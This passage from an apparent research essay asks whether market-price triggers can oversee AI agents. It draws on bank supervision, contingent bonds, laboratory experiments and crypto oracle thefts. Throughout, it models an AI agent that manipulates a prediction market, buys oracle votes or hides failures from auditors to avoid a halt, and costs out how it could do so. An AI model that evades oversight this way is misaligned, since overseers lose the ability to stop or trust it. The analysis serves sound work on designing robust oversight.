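The optimists reply that an agent loses money each time someone corrects the price, however much a false reading is worth to it. The suspected manipulator on Intrade, for example, lost millions of dollars.

*Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) examines a manipulator who doesn't care about profit or loss in the market. The example is an assistant professor up for tenure who wants a market to predict many citations for a paper, and who would pay more than $1 for a contract that pays at most $1. If the other trader knows about the manipulator and trades afterwards, they ignore the false report and the manipulation has no effect. If the other trader suspects nothing, the manipulator imitates someone with the strongest possible evidence. If the other trader is suspicious but not certain, the manipulator sometimes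 imitates someone with slightly weaker evidence, because the most extreme report could be too obvious.

All three results depend on someone trading after the manipulator. A manipulator who trades last pushes the price as far as they can. A trigger based on the price at a known moment gives manipulators an opportunity to do this, and their later losses can't undo a decision that has already been triggered.

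An example shows when losses would matter. Suppose a sponsor runs a market on whether next month's audit will find that an agent concealed a failure, and a price above 10% halts the agent until the audit. The evidence supports a probability of 30%, but the agent pushes the price down to 9%. The sponsor uses the logarithmic market scoring rule, a common formula for automated dealers in prediction markets, which pays someone who moves the probability from *p* to *q* *b* × ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and *b* × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not. A negative amount is a loss. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets the market's depth.

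With *b* at $100,000, the agent loses about $120,400 if the audit finds a concealed failure and gains about $26,200 if it does not. The true odds of these outcomes are 30% and 70%, so the agent loses about $17,800 per push on average. As in the pool, the agent needs much more capital than it expects to lose.

If other traders restored the price once a day, holding it down for 30 days would cost the agent about $530,000 on average. If they restored it every hour, the average cost would be about $12.8 million, and the agent would have to tie up about $87 million. So losses can drain even a rich manipulator if other traders keep coming back with enough money and the agent needs the false reading for a long time. But an agent that needs only one false reading, when the trigger grants an irreversible approval, would have to pay to move the price only once.

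The reply is therefore right on one point, that even an agent willing to pay anything can lose only what it has or can borrow. For such an agent, it is more useful to compare the cost of manipulation with the agent's budget than with *B*, which may be unknown or practically unlimited. A market's sponsor may never learn how much an agent wants to avoid a halt, but might be able to find out or restrict how much money it controls.

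### Whether the cost can grow with the decision

The view that a signal is only as safe as it is expensive to move offers limited reassurance, because the expense depends on how far the truth lies beyond a threshold, not on how much is at stake. The further beyond it the truth lies, the larger the error needed to hide it. In the $10 million pool, hiding a price 9% below the threshold takes an error by a factor of 1.1. Hiding a price at half the threshold takes a factor of 2, which costs about 50 times as much for the same reserves. But if the threshold for halting an agent is a 10% risk of disaster, an 11% risk calls for a halt just as surely as a 50% risk, and is far cheaper to hide.

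Otherwise, the cost of moving a price doesn't automatically rise with the stakes. People put money into a pool to earn fees, so if an AI developer starts using the pool's price to approve deployments, *B* rises at once but the reserves stay the same. Important questions might attract more traders, as Hanson expects, but depth can also vanish when people need it most. Zbandut and Goldstein report that people who supply a pool's money tend to withdraw it faster when prices move unusually far. They also think oracle errors are more likely in a crisis, because volatility makes manipulation more rewarding while a congested network delays price updates.

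A sponsor could pay to make a market deeper. In the audit market, making each push cost the agent $100 million on average would require a *b* of about $563 million. If the market opened at 50%, the sponsor could lose up to $390 million. Trading pools are worse value near the threshold. For a 10% error to cost $100 million, a constant-product pool would need about $44 billion in dollars, plus tokens of equal value. These sums buy protection against a single push. A government might think them worthwhile for a few very important decisions, but they would be hard to justify for routine ones.

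Another option is to reduce the gain from moving the signal. A lending program can do this by limiting how much people borrow against a thinly traded token, but an overseer cannot limit how much an agent wants to continue. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed paying forecasters who have a stake in a decision enough to make honesty their best choice. As Huang and Shoham point out, this requires knowing how large the stake is and having enough money to match it, and it fails if the forecaster does not care about money.

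The remaining option is to limit the agent's budget. If an overseer could reliably hold it below the cost of producing a single false reading, the agent could not afford to manipulate the signal, whatever its motives. The limit would have to cover loans, money held under other names and any allies willing to trade on the agent's behalf, and the overseer would have to lower it whenever the market became thinner.

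## The case that acting on a signal makes it less informative

The third objection to market triggers is that traders who expect a decision to depend on a price will factor that decision into the price. Limiting an agent's budget would not remove this objection.

*Self-Destroying Prophecies* (Birchler and Facchinetti, 2007) gives an example from bank supervision. Investors demand extra interest from a bank that might default. Suppose a supervisor promises to step in whenever the extra interest reaches 5% a year, and always saves the bank. Investors would then have no reason to demand 5%, so the supervisor would never act. But if the supervisor never acts, the bank might fail, so investors should demand 5%.

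A market on AI risk could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system causes a specified disaster, and a price above 10 cents halts the system. If the risk is 30% without a halt and close to zero with one, traders who expect a halt will pay almost nothing for the contract. The price then stays below 10 cents and the system keeps running. In 2003 a US defence department agency planned an exchange for bets on events such as terrorist attacks, hoping to prevent them, but a political and moral outcry ended the plan. Birchler and Facchinetti point out that even the few economists who commented never asked whether a price could both predict an attack and help prevent it.

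Bond prices offer some evidence that investors anticipate rescues. Birchler and Facchinetti cite research by DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues, who found that the extra interest on a troubled American bank's bonds fell after examiners gave the bank an unexpectedly bad report. Investors apparently thought the report would force regulators to act. Birchler and Facchinetti also warn that studies showing prices predict bank trouble come from a period when supervisors probably paid little attention to those prices. Prices that have predicted trouble well may therefore do so less well once they are used as a trigger.

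### Two banks with the same price

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) works out when a supervisor can still learn from a price. To illustrate the model, suppose a rescue adds $2 to the value of each share in a bank. Rescues are costly, so the supervisor wants to help only banks whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $5. Traders know what the shares are worth, but the supervisor sees only the price. The table shows the price if traders expect the supervisor to make the right decision every time.

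| Share value without a rescue | Right decision | Price |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | Rescue | $4.50 |
| $3.50 | Rescue | $5.50 |
| $4.50 | Rescue | $6.50 |
| $5.50 | Leave alone | $5.50 |
| $6.50 | Leave alone | $6.50 |
| $7.50 | Leave alone | $7.50 |

A price of $5.50 could belong to a failing bank that traders expect the supervisor to rescue, or to a healthier bank that they expect the supervisor to leave alone. Every price between $5 and $7 is ambiguous in this way. Because traders expect a rescue, the failing bank's price never falls to the level that should have prompted one.

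The supervisor cannot solve this by choosing a fixed response to $5.50. If that price always leads to a rescue, the healthier bank's shares are worth $7.50, and nobody will sell them for $5.50. If it never does, the failing bank's shares are worth $3.50, and nobody will pay $5.50. Bond and colleagues show that if the supervisor has no other information, no consistent set of prices exists. They interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money.

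An inspection can show which of the two banks it is. Suppose an inspection estimates what the shares would be worth without a rescue, and is never wrong by more than 90 cents. If the price is $5.50 and the inspection gives $4.20, the value without a rescue cannot be $5.50, so the supervisor should step in. If the error could be as large as $1.20, an estimate of $4.50 would fit both banks. In general, the two possible values differ by the effect of the rescue, *T*, so the largest possible error must be less than *T*/2, which is $1 in this example.

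An inspection that only just meets this standard may not be enough. Suppose traders expect the supervisor to rescue some banks worth slightly more than $5. The chance of a rescue raises those banks' share price to that of banks worth slightly less than $5. The inspection cannot always tell such similar banks apart, so the supervisor rescues some of the wrong ones, as traders expected. Bond and colleagues find that a supervisor who relies on share prices can intervene too often, while one who relies on debt prices can intervene too rarely. Only a more precise inspection rules these outcomes out.

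They conclude that a supervisor needs good information of its own, even though their model generously assumes that traders know the truth.

The problem disappears if the intervention lowers the price. For example, a forced sale of a bank's assets might protect depositors at the shareholders' expense. If it took $2 off the share value, a bank worth $4.50 would trade at $2.50 and one worth $5.50 would trade at $5.50. Banks with different values would trade at different prices, so a supervisor could make the right decision without an inspection. This suggests that an AI developer's share price, which a halt would probably push down, could be easier to interpret than the price of a contract on the disaster the halt would prevent. But the share price would also depend on many things unrelated to safety.

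### Responses that keep the price readable

The contradiction in the 5% example arises because the supervisor removes all the risk. Birchler and Facchinetti consider a supervisor who halves it instead. If bond prices imply a 3% risk of failure, this supervisor can infer that the risk would be 6% without intervention and halve it to the 3% that investors expected. The price stays informative as long as banks that started out riskier remain riskier after the supervisor acts. Zero tolerance, or any fixed target for risk, destroys the information because it gives every bank the same price.

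Their cost model shows why a supervisor might choose a graded response. Suppose a bank's failure would cost society $1 billion, and dividing the risk of failure by 1 + *a* costs $10 million × *a*. The policy with the lowest total expected cost cuts a 4% risk to 2%, a 9% risk to 3% and a 25% risk to 5%. The supervisor can work out the original risk from any of these reduced risks.

Now suppose that any action adds a fixed cost of $10 million, perhaps because it attracts public criticism or makes depositors panic. Action is then worthwhile only if the original risk is above 4%. A price that implies a 3% risk could mean a 3% risk that the supervisor will ignore, or a 9% risk that the supervisor will cut to 3%. Halting an AI system is an all-or-nothing step with large fixed costs, so it would create this ambiguity. Slowing its deployment or requiring more tests, in proportion to the risk, would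 leave more information in the price.

Bond and colleagues suggest adding a prediction market on whether the supervisor will step in. At a share price of $5.50, a contract trading near $1 would point to the failing bank, and one trading near zero would point to the healthier bank. In theory this works however little the supervisor knows, as long as everyone can verify whether the supervisor acted. Another option is a contract on the disaster that is void if a halt occurs, though such markets have their own biases.

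The supervisor could also watch the prices of both shares and debt, or publish the inspection's result before trading, but these remedies help only if it already has moderately good information. A bank that knows inspectors will publish what they find may also give them less access, and an AI developer could do the same.

### Rules that resist a small push

A supervisor could instead commit to a rule based only on the price. Bond and colleagues show that this restores consistent prices, but only if the supervisor accepts wrong decisions over a range of values at least as wide as the intervention's effect. *Market-Based Mechanisms* (Valenzuela-Stookey and Poggi, 2021) examines which rules of this kind also resist manipulation.

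They require that the response not change abruptly at any price that could actually occur, because a trader could then change the decision by moving the price slightly when it is near that point. They also require that the rule lead to only one outcome for each true state of affairs, so that traders' moods cannot determine the outcome. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, but meeting both means the price must move in only one direction as the underlying situation improves, which rules out prices like those in the table.

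In one of their examples, an international lender bases the size of an emergency loan on the price of a country's bonds. The lender can follow its ideal policy if bondholders would no longer welcome a loan by the point where it wants to stop lending. If they would still welcome one at that point, the lender has to compromise by reducing the loan gradually.

For the bank, a compromise might provide the full $2 rescue at prices up to $6.00 and reduce it steadily to nothing at $6.10. A bank worth $4 would then receive $2 and trade at $6.00. One worth $5.05 would receive $1 and trade at $6.05, and one worth $6.10 would receive nothing. Each price now corresponds to one underlying value, but some banks worth less than $5 get too little help, and some worth more get help they should not have.

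This protection is weakest against traders who can move the price, as a well-funded AI agent might. Valenzuela-Stookey and Poggi assume that each trader is too small to move it noticeably. In the example, a trader who could raise the price from $6.00 to $6.05 would halve the rescue. If the reduction were spread over a dollar, the same push would reduce the help by only 10 cents. But the supervisor's decisions would also be less accurate, because they would be wrong over a range of values $3 wide, up from $2.10.

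### Fixed triggers and self-fulfilling alarms

Some economists wanted a bank's contingent bonds (CoCos) to convert into shares when its share price fell, so that conversion would not rely on a supervisor's judgement. Conversion could raise or lower the value of the existing shares, depending on how many shares the bondholders received.

Suppose conversion takes $2 off each existing share, the trigger is $5 and a bank's shares are worth $5.50 without conversion. If traders expect no conversion, they pay $5.50 and the trigger does not fire. If they expect conversion, they pay $3.50 and it does. Either expectation proves correct, so a false alarm can be self-fulfilling. An automatic trigger fires at $3.50 regardless, but a supervisor with discretion could avoid this mistake by reasoning that a bank worth $3.50 without conversion would trade at $1.50 if traders expected conversion.

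If conversion adds $2 instead, a bank whose shares are worth $3.50 without conversion has no consistent price. A price of $3.50 would trigger conversion, but conversion would raise the shares' value to $5.50, which is too high to trigger it.

Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, argued that a market trigger for contingent convertible bonds (CoCos) produces a single consistent price only if investors expect conversion to transfer no value between shareholders and bondholders. That would prevent CoCos from punishing a bank's managers for taking too much risk. But Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error in the proof. They showed that in a model with continuous trading and uncertainty, the possibility of two self-fulfilling prices disappears, so a single price can exist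 even when conversion hurts shareholders.

The correction makes price triggers more promising, but in the model the value of the bank's assets changes smoothly. News that an AI agent had concealed a failure could change the outlook suddenly, so the result may not apply to oversight.

*Market-Triggered Contingent Capital with Incomplete Information* also derives a single outcome, by assuming that traders have different private information. In that model, the chance of conversion depends on the bank's condition and also rises with how much conversion would dilute existing shareholders.

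Stock-market circuit breakers can also give traders a reason to trade in ways that set off the alarm sooner. China introduced one on January 4, 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on its first day and again on January 7, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended it that evening.

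Traders who expect a halt may sell early, while they still can, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. After each pause in China, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so traders had a strong reason to sell quickly. But bad economic news and a falling currency were also pushing share prices down that week, and it is unclear from this episode how much of the fall the rule caused.

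### When a false alarm pays for itself

Self-fulfilling alarms also change how profitable manipulation can be. The cost calculations for trading pools assumed that manipulation doesn't change an asset's true value. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, show that manipulation can be profitable when a real decision follows the price and changes that value.

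In their model, a firm looks at its share price before deciding whether to invest in a project, because a speculator may know something the firm does not. Suppose the project is equally likely to gain $30 million or lose $20 million. It is worth $5 million on average, so the firm should go ahead unless it learns something bad. A speculator who knows nothing about the project sells borrowed shares, then sells more to push the price down. The firm mistakes the fall for bad news and cancels the project. This costs shareholders $5 million on average, and the speculator profits by buying the shares back at a lower price.

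An uninformed speculator also gains by selling shares at too high a price. Other traders value the shares more highly because the speculator might be informed, in which case the price would help the firm make a better decision. The uninformed speculator knows that this benefit will not appear.

Buying does not work in the same way, because a speculator who pushed the price up might persuade the firm to invest in a bad project, which would reduce the value of the speculator's own shares. Goldstein and Guembel find that manipulation by selling occurs when the project is not too attractive to begin with, when its outcome is very uncertain, or when the firm expects to learn a lot from the market. An overseer would be most tempted to consult a market under much the same conditions.

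If an AI developer's share price could trigger a halt, a rival might sell the shares, cause a needless halt and profit from the fall. A shareholder might also profit by suppressing an alarm, because a safety halt protects the public and may hurt shareholders even when it is justified. Goldstein and Guembel do not analyse this case. In their model, the firm is trying to increase its own value, so a wrong decision hurts its shareholders.

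### Fixed triggers and regulators in the laboratory

Real CoCos cannot show how well price triggers work. As of 2015, every existing issue used accounting ratios as its trigger, and no bank had yet breached one, according to Davis and Prescott's *Fixed Prices and Regulatory Discretion as Triggers for Contingent Capital Conversion*. Accounting ratios do not depend on traders' expectations, but they tend to lag behind a bank's true condition.

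*An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) tested price triggers in a laboratory with 424 students. In each round, ten people traded an asset with a true value between $2 and $8 in laboratory money. To give people a reason to trade, the experimenters made the asset worth 60 cents less to four of them. Traders knew their own value but not whether it was the higher or the lower one. Conversion was the right decision if the true value was below $5. Conversion raised the asset's value by $2 in some rounds and lowered it by $2 in others.

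Davis and colleagues compared a fixed trigger with students acting as regulators. The trigger fired if the median price was below $5. The students saw the median price and earned money for correct decisions. In some sessions, they also saw a prediction market on whether conversion would happen.

Most mistakes occurred near the threshold, as the theory predicts. When conversion raised the asset's value, the fixed trigger failed to fire in 58% of rounds with a true value between $4.40 and $4.99. When conversion lowered the value, the trigger fired needlessly in 67% of rounds with a true value between $5.00 and $5.59.

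The regulators' mistakes covered a wider range of values. When conversion raised the asset's value, they decided wrongly 34% of the time just below the threshold and 50% of the time just above it. When conversion lowered the value, they still decided wrongly 45% of the time just above the threshold, although in theory they could have worked out the truth from any price. Traders often allowed for only part of the $2 loss, which produced prices that should never occur in theory, and the regulators took those prices as a sign of trouble.

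In theory, the prediction market should have solved the problem. It made prices more accurate, and it reduced mistakes in most ranges when conversion raised the asset's value. But it did not help when the true value was between $5.00 and $5.59. The contract's average price in that range was 52 cents, so the regulators learned almost nothing from it about which way the decision would go.

Davis and Prescott then ran 12 more sessions in which some regulators paid a penalty for converting needlessly and others learned the asset's true value in about half the rounds. Traders knew that regulators might learn the value, but not in which rounds. The table gives approximate error rates across all values, calculated from Davis and Prescott's estimates.

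| Who decides | Wrong decisions when conversion raises the value | Wrong decisions when conversion lowers the value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 17% | 13% |
| Regulator who sees only the price | 19% | 7% |
| Regulator with a penalty for needless conversion | 28% | 7% |
| Regulator who knows the true value half the time | 17% | 5% |
| The same regulator in rounds without that knowledge | 30% | 11% |

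Regulators did better than the fixed trigger when conversion lowered the asset's value. When conversion raised the value, the fixed trigger was at least as accurate overall, and regulators who saw only the price made more needless conversions.

When conversion raised the value, it helped surprisingly little for regulators to know the truth half the time. Traders thought the regulators might be informed, so they were quicker to include the benefit of conversion in the price. This produced more of the ambiguous prices between $5 and $7, and the regulators made more mistakes in rounds when they had only the price. An overseer with occasional access to an AI developer's records could face the same difficulty.

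These experiments probably understate the dangers of a trigger in a real market. The participants were students who earned about $23 on average, and none had a much larger budget than the others. They also held no CoCos, so they could not profit by driving the share price down to force a conversion.

### How much an overseer has to know

An overseer can keep its largest possible error below half the effect of the intervention without already knowing the right decision. Suppose an inspection with a maximum error of 90 cents values the bank's shares at $5.20. The true value could be anywhere from $4.30 to $6.10, so the supervisor cannot tell from the inspection alone whether the bank needs a rescue. If the market price is $5.50, the true value must be either $3.50 or $5.50. The inspection rules out $3.50, so the supervisor can be confident that the bank does not need a rescue.

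A milder intervention makes fewer prices ambiguous, but an overseer needs more precise information to interpret the ones that are still ambiguous. If a rescue adds only 50 cents to the share value, the inspection has to be accurate to within 25 cents.

The hardest condition to meet for AI oversight may be the limit on how wrong an inspection can be. Bond and colleagues assume that an inspection can rule some possibilities out completely. An agent that can hide its failures from auditors could make their estimates wrong by an unknown amount. The overseer might then wrongly believe that the audit had settled what the price meant. Before relying on a market signal, an overseer would need evidence that its audits can detect concealed failures, such as results from tests on systems with known faults.

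## What manipulated price oracles have cost and yielded

If a signal is only as safe as it is expensive to move, we would expect people to manipulate prices wherever a program will pay out more than the manipulation costs. Crypto lending is a good place to test this, because both the trades and the withdrawals are publicly recorded on blockchains.

In most recorded thefts, a false price made a borrower's collateral look more valuable than it was, and a lending program approved a loan it should have refused. Programs have also sold the collateral of borrowers whose loans were sound, and some of these costly false alarms happened without anyone manipulating the price.

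### Loans approved on a false price

The Ethereum lending program bZx lost money twice in four days in February 2020. On February 15, a faulty safety check let a trader distort a bitcoin price with bZx's own funds and make about $350,000. On February 18, someone took a flash loan of 7,500 ether, then worth about $2 million, and more than doubled the price of a token meant to be worth $1. bZx valued collateral at that price, so it lent far too much against the token. The attacker made about $635,000.

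The false price on February 18 existed only within a single transaction, so arbitrageurs had no chance to correct it. Kaihua Qin and colleagues at Imperial College London found that the attacker paid only a transaction fee of roughly $120. They also calculated that each attacker could have taken about twice as much, so the amount stolen can understate what a false price was worth. bZx's developers paused the program after each attack, then switched to Chainlink, an oracle network that combines prices from many sources.

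Other developers kept making the same mistake. In January 2026 Makina, a program that invests depositors' money, still valued some of its holdings at the latest price in a single trading pool. Clawditor's *Makina Finance* (2026) puts the attacker's flash loan at $280 million and the theft at $4.13 million, or about $68 borrowed for every dollar taken. Makina paused the program and offered the attacker a 10% reward for returning the money, but Coinmonks' *Makina's $4M Hack due to Oracle Manipulation* reported soon afterwards that none of it had been returned.

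Inverse Finance, another lending program, relied on an average price, but over too short a period to protect it. On April 2, 2022, an attacker with about $3 million in ether raised the price of Inverse's own token roughly fiftyfold on a small exchange. The false price had to last only from one block to the next, a matter of seconds, for Inverse to lend the attacker $15.6 million. In *ACon²*, Park, Bastani and Kim (2022) name the short averaging window as the main cause. They add that Chainlink offered no price for the token, because the people who run its feeds have little reason to cover minor coins.

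Inverse stopped new borrowing and promised to repay the losses. In June 2022 it lost another $5.8 million through a different price feed.

A much larger theft hit Mango Markets, a trading and lending program on the Solana blockchain, in October 2022. The trader Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts, which held $5 million each according to the risk-analysis firm Chaos Labs. One account bought contracts on Mango's own token from the other at an average of $0.0382. The token's price then rose about 24-fold, to about $0.91, which gave the buying account a paper profit of $421 million. Mango counted this profit as collateral and lent $116 million against it, all it had available. This took less than an hour, and the token then fell to $0.02.

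Mango's operators paused the program. Eisenberg proposed a settlement and voted for it with tokens he had just withdrawn, but the proposal failed. Mango's token holders later accepted a deal that let him keep part of what he had withdrawn. He returned $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. Mango closed in 2025.

A week after the Mango theft, someone emptied Moola Market, a smaller lender, in much the same way. Chaos Labs reports that the attacker started with 243,000 units of the cryptocurrency CELO, then worth about $180,000, and that Moola lost about $9 million. The attacker returned most of it and kept a reward.

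In February 2026 an attacker took about $10.2 million from YieldBlox, a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain, emptying its reserves. The pool accepted a token called USTRY as collateral. Halborn's *Explained the YieldBlox Hack February 2026* says that the token's market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell, had withdrawn. For a time there was no real trading, so the oracle's average was based only on the attacker's trades. After the theft, Stellar's main validators, the organisations that confirm transactions on the network, froze $7.2 million of the stolen funds in the attacker's accounts.

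The cost of manipulation at YieldBlox fell sharply after the market maker left, although nobody had changed the protocol's rules, so any earlier cost estimate would have been useless by the time of the attack.

### Alarms that should not have gone off

Compound, a large lending program, took the price of DAI from the exchange Coinbase. DAI is meant to be worth $1, but on November 26, 2020, its price on Coinbase briefly rose to about $1.30. Anyone who had borrowed DAI then appeared to owe 30% more. A borrower whose ratio of adjusted collateral to debt was 1.25 would have dropped to 0.96, below the level at which anyone may force a sale of the collateral.

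Liquidators sold about $89 million of collateral and earned an 8% bonus, around $7 million, at the borrowers' expense. Somebody could therefore have profited from causing the spike, but nobody has shown that anyone did. In 2021 Compound replaced Coinbase's price with Chainlink's.

Five years later, a similar dispute arose over Binance. The exchange let customers use three unusual tokens as collateral and valued them at its own market prices. On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on China and the crypto market fell. One of the tokens, USDe, dropped to about 65 cents on Binance while trading near $1 elsewhere. Another, which represents a claim on ether, briefly lost most of its value there. Binance's system closed the positions of customers who had pledged these tokens. The exchange later paid about $283 million in compensation.

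Some traders alleged a deliberate attack, but manipulation was not shown. The timing is suggestive because the crash fell between October 6, when Binance announced that it would change how it valued two of the tokens, and October 14, when the change was due. Binance replied that the tokens lost their value between 21:36 and 22:16 UTC, after the wider market had already reached its low. A panic in which market makers withdrew would explain the same prices. Binance brought the new valuation method forward and set a minimum price for USDe.

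Forced closures across all exchanges totaled more than $19 billion that day, but this is a poor measure of the three tokens' effect. Most of those positions would have closed anyway because prices were falling everywhere.

*Exploits Targeting External Dependencies Have Cost DeFi Over $630 Million in 2026* (Carbon DeFi, 2026) describes a clearer case from July 2026, in which an attacker fed a false, very low bitcoin price to a program that issued a digital dollar against bitcoin. This set off a false alarm in which the program treated sound loans as failing and let the attacker seize the collateral, for a gain of about $912,000. The digital dollar fell from about $1 to $0.0014.

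Oracle mistakes can do more damage than attacks. In February 2026, the lending program Moonwell lost $1.78 million because a faulty oracle drastically undervalued a token. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, had co-written the code.

A month later, Aave priced another token 2.85% too low, and liquidators sold about $26 million of collateral (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*). The error came from a component that Aave had installed to guard against manipulation by limiting how fast the token's reported price can rise. Many of the borrowers were close to the liquidation limit, and an error of this size lowers a ratio of 1.02 to 0.99. Such an error is cheap to produce in most markets, so the incident also shows how much a small price distortion could achieve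 when many decisions are close to the same threshold.

### When token holders decide what happened

Polymarket ran a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. In late March the two governments had signed nothing, and the contract was trading at around 9 cents. It then rose to a dollar and paid out as if they had agreed, though they didn't sign a deal until April 30. The contract's trading volume was about $7 million.

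Polymarket sends disputed results to UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote on what happened. This price was wrong because it followed their ruling, not because traders had pushed it there and held it. One holder reportedly cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes, through three accounts.

Some Polymarket users alleged that large token holders who voted had bet on the result. Others blamed carelessness, because UMA fines voters in the minority, which encourages them to vote as they expect others to. Neither explanation has been proved. Polymarket said the ruling went against its users' expectations but refused refunds. In August 2025 UMA began allowing only approved accounts to propose results, but token holders still vote on disputes.

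Whatever the motive, the case shows what buying a ruling would involve. The 5 million tokens were worth several million dollars, and the holder still owned them after the vote. A holder is fined a small share of the stake only if the attempt fails, so the main cost of a successful false ruling is any fall in the token's price if people lose confidence in the oracle. As with trading pools, most people lack the capital to try this, but a rich agent would have it.

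Votes also don't automatically cost more when more depends on the answer. In July 2025, UMA's voters settled a dispute over whether President Zelensky had worn a suit, for a contract that had drawn more than $200 million of trading. All UMA tokens together were then worth around $100 million. If an oversight trigger relied on a prediction market about an AI agent's conduct, the agent might find it cheaper to buy votes on the outcome than to hold down the price.

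### What the incidents have in common

The table compares the main cases. Where the response was a forced sale, borrowers lost less than the total shown, because the sales also paid off their debts.

| Incident | False reading | Automatic response | Capital used | Taken or lost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bZx, February 18, 2020 | $1 token priced above $2 | Approved a loan | $2 million, borrowed | $635,000 taken | One transaction |
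| Compound, November 2020 | $1 coin priced at $1.30 | Forced sales | No manipulator identified | $89 million sold | Brief |
| Inverse Finance, April 2022 | Token at 50 times its price | Approved loans | $3 million | $15.6 million taken | Seconds |
| Mango Markets, October 2022 | Token at up to 24 times its price | Approved loans | $10 million | $116 million taken | Under an hour |
| Polymarket, March 2025 | Unsigned deal reported as agreed | Paid the wrong side | Tokens worth several million dollars | $7 million contract | Never reversed |
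| Binance, October 2025 | $1 token priced at $0.65 | Forced closures | No manipulator shown | $283 million compensation | 40 minutes |
| Makina, January 2026 | Inflated value of its holdings | Overpaid a withdrawal | $280 million, borrowed | $4.13 million taken | One transaction |

The thefts support the cost view. In each, the price came from a market that was small compared with the money the program would pay out. Mango's own token was thinly traded, but Mango would lend everything it held based on that token's price. The attackers at Moola and YieldBlox also took everything available. So the most useful estimate of what a false reading is worth, at least to a thief, is the total the program can pay out at once.

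False prices do tend to correct themselves, as the optimists say. Mango's token ended up lower than it started, and DAI returned to $1. But in every price case in the table, the correction came too late to matter because the programs had already acted. In the two cases that took place in a single transaction, it could not have come in time.

People reacted even more slowly. Mango's operators were able to pause their program, but did so only after the money was gone. Liyi Zhou and colleagues studied 181 attacks of all kinds on crypto finance between 2018 and 2022 and found that 56% involved more than one transaction, which in principle gave defenders time to step in, though perhaps only seconds or minutes.

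Much of the recovery came later, from people who could reverse the result or negotiate over it. Validators froze most of the YieldBlox money, Eisenberg returned more than half of what he took, and Binance paid compensation out of its own funds. An overseer could likewise reverse a decision such as a needless halt, but nobody can take back an AI model's weights once the developer has published them.

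Every false price in the table lasted less than an hour, because a thief needs only one wrong approval. These cases are therefore a fair guide to a trigger that approves a deployment, but a much weaker guide to an AI agent that has to keep an alarm from going off for weeks.

### Whether the law adds to the cost

A human manipulator also risks prison, which could easily outweigh the trading losses. The Mango case suggests that prison is not certain, so people who design triggers cannot rely on it as a deterrent.

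Eisenberg called the trade a legal strategy. In April 2024, a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions on May 23, 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that this left the Justice Department to decide whether to retry him on those two charges.

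The judge acquitted Eisenberg outright of wire fraud, which requires a false statement. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that Mango had no terms of service and that the judge saw no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. Mango's program had measured the value of the collateral itself, so in the judge's view Eisenberg had told it nothing untrue. On this reasoning, someone who moves a price and so causes a program, such as an automatic trigger, to produce a wrong result may not have lied to anybody.

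The ruling does not make such conduct lawful in general. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge gave no weight to what Mango's code allowed when he considered Eisenberg's trades on other platforms. He assessed those trades by their effect on the broader market.

Prosecutors appealed the acquittal and filed their argument on December 22, 2025. They say the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango told borrowers in its user guide that they must pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also compare deceiving Mango's program to deceiving the software banks use to approve loans, which nobody thinks is legal. There appears to be no ruling yet.

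Another judge, Jessica Clarke, reasoned similarly on November 16, 2026, when she acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who had made about $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting other people's trading bots. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she compared the case with Eisenberg's and found no material misrepresentation. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Her opinion covers only the charges at trial and leaves open whether the brothers broke other laws.

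Both judges gave weight to the absence of terms of use. As an inexpensive precaution, the operator of a trigger could therefore require every participant to accept rules that forbid trading to influence the trigger. That would make a prosecution easier, but it would not help against someone prosecutors cannot identify.

Regulators also pursued Mango itself. Blockworks reported that two entities behind it agreed to pay $700,000 in penalties to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Mango Labs, a company involved in the project, later tried to get out of the settlement because the SEC had become friendlier to crypto, but a judge refused in January 2026 (Keely, 2026, *Mango Labs' 'Buyer's Remorse' Can't Undo SEC Settlement*). Mango's token holders also agreed to offer the Commodity Futures Trading Commission $500,000 over alleged registration and compliance failures (Law360,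 *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Eisenberg*). That commission has its own civil case against Eisenberg, filed in January 2023.

### Losses by year, and what nobody records

No regulator appears to publish an annual count of losses from manipulated oracles, and private counts differ in what they include. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, with losses of $403.2 million. Mango alone accounts for more than a quarter of that. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, used a different database and put losses for 2024 at $8.8 million. But it listed flash-loan attacks separately, at $33.8 million, and many of those work by distorting a price. The 2022 and 2024 figures therefore can't show how far losses fell.

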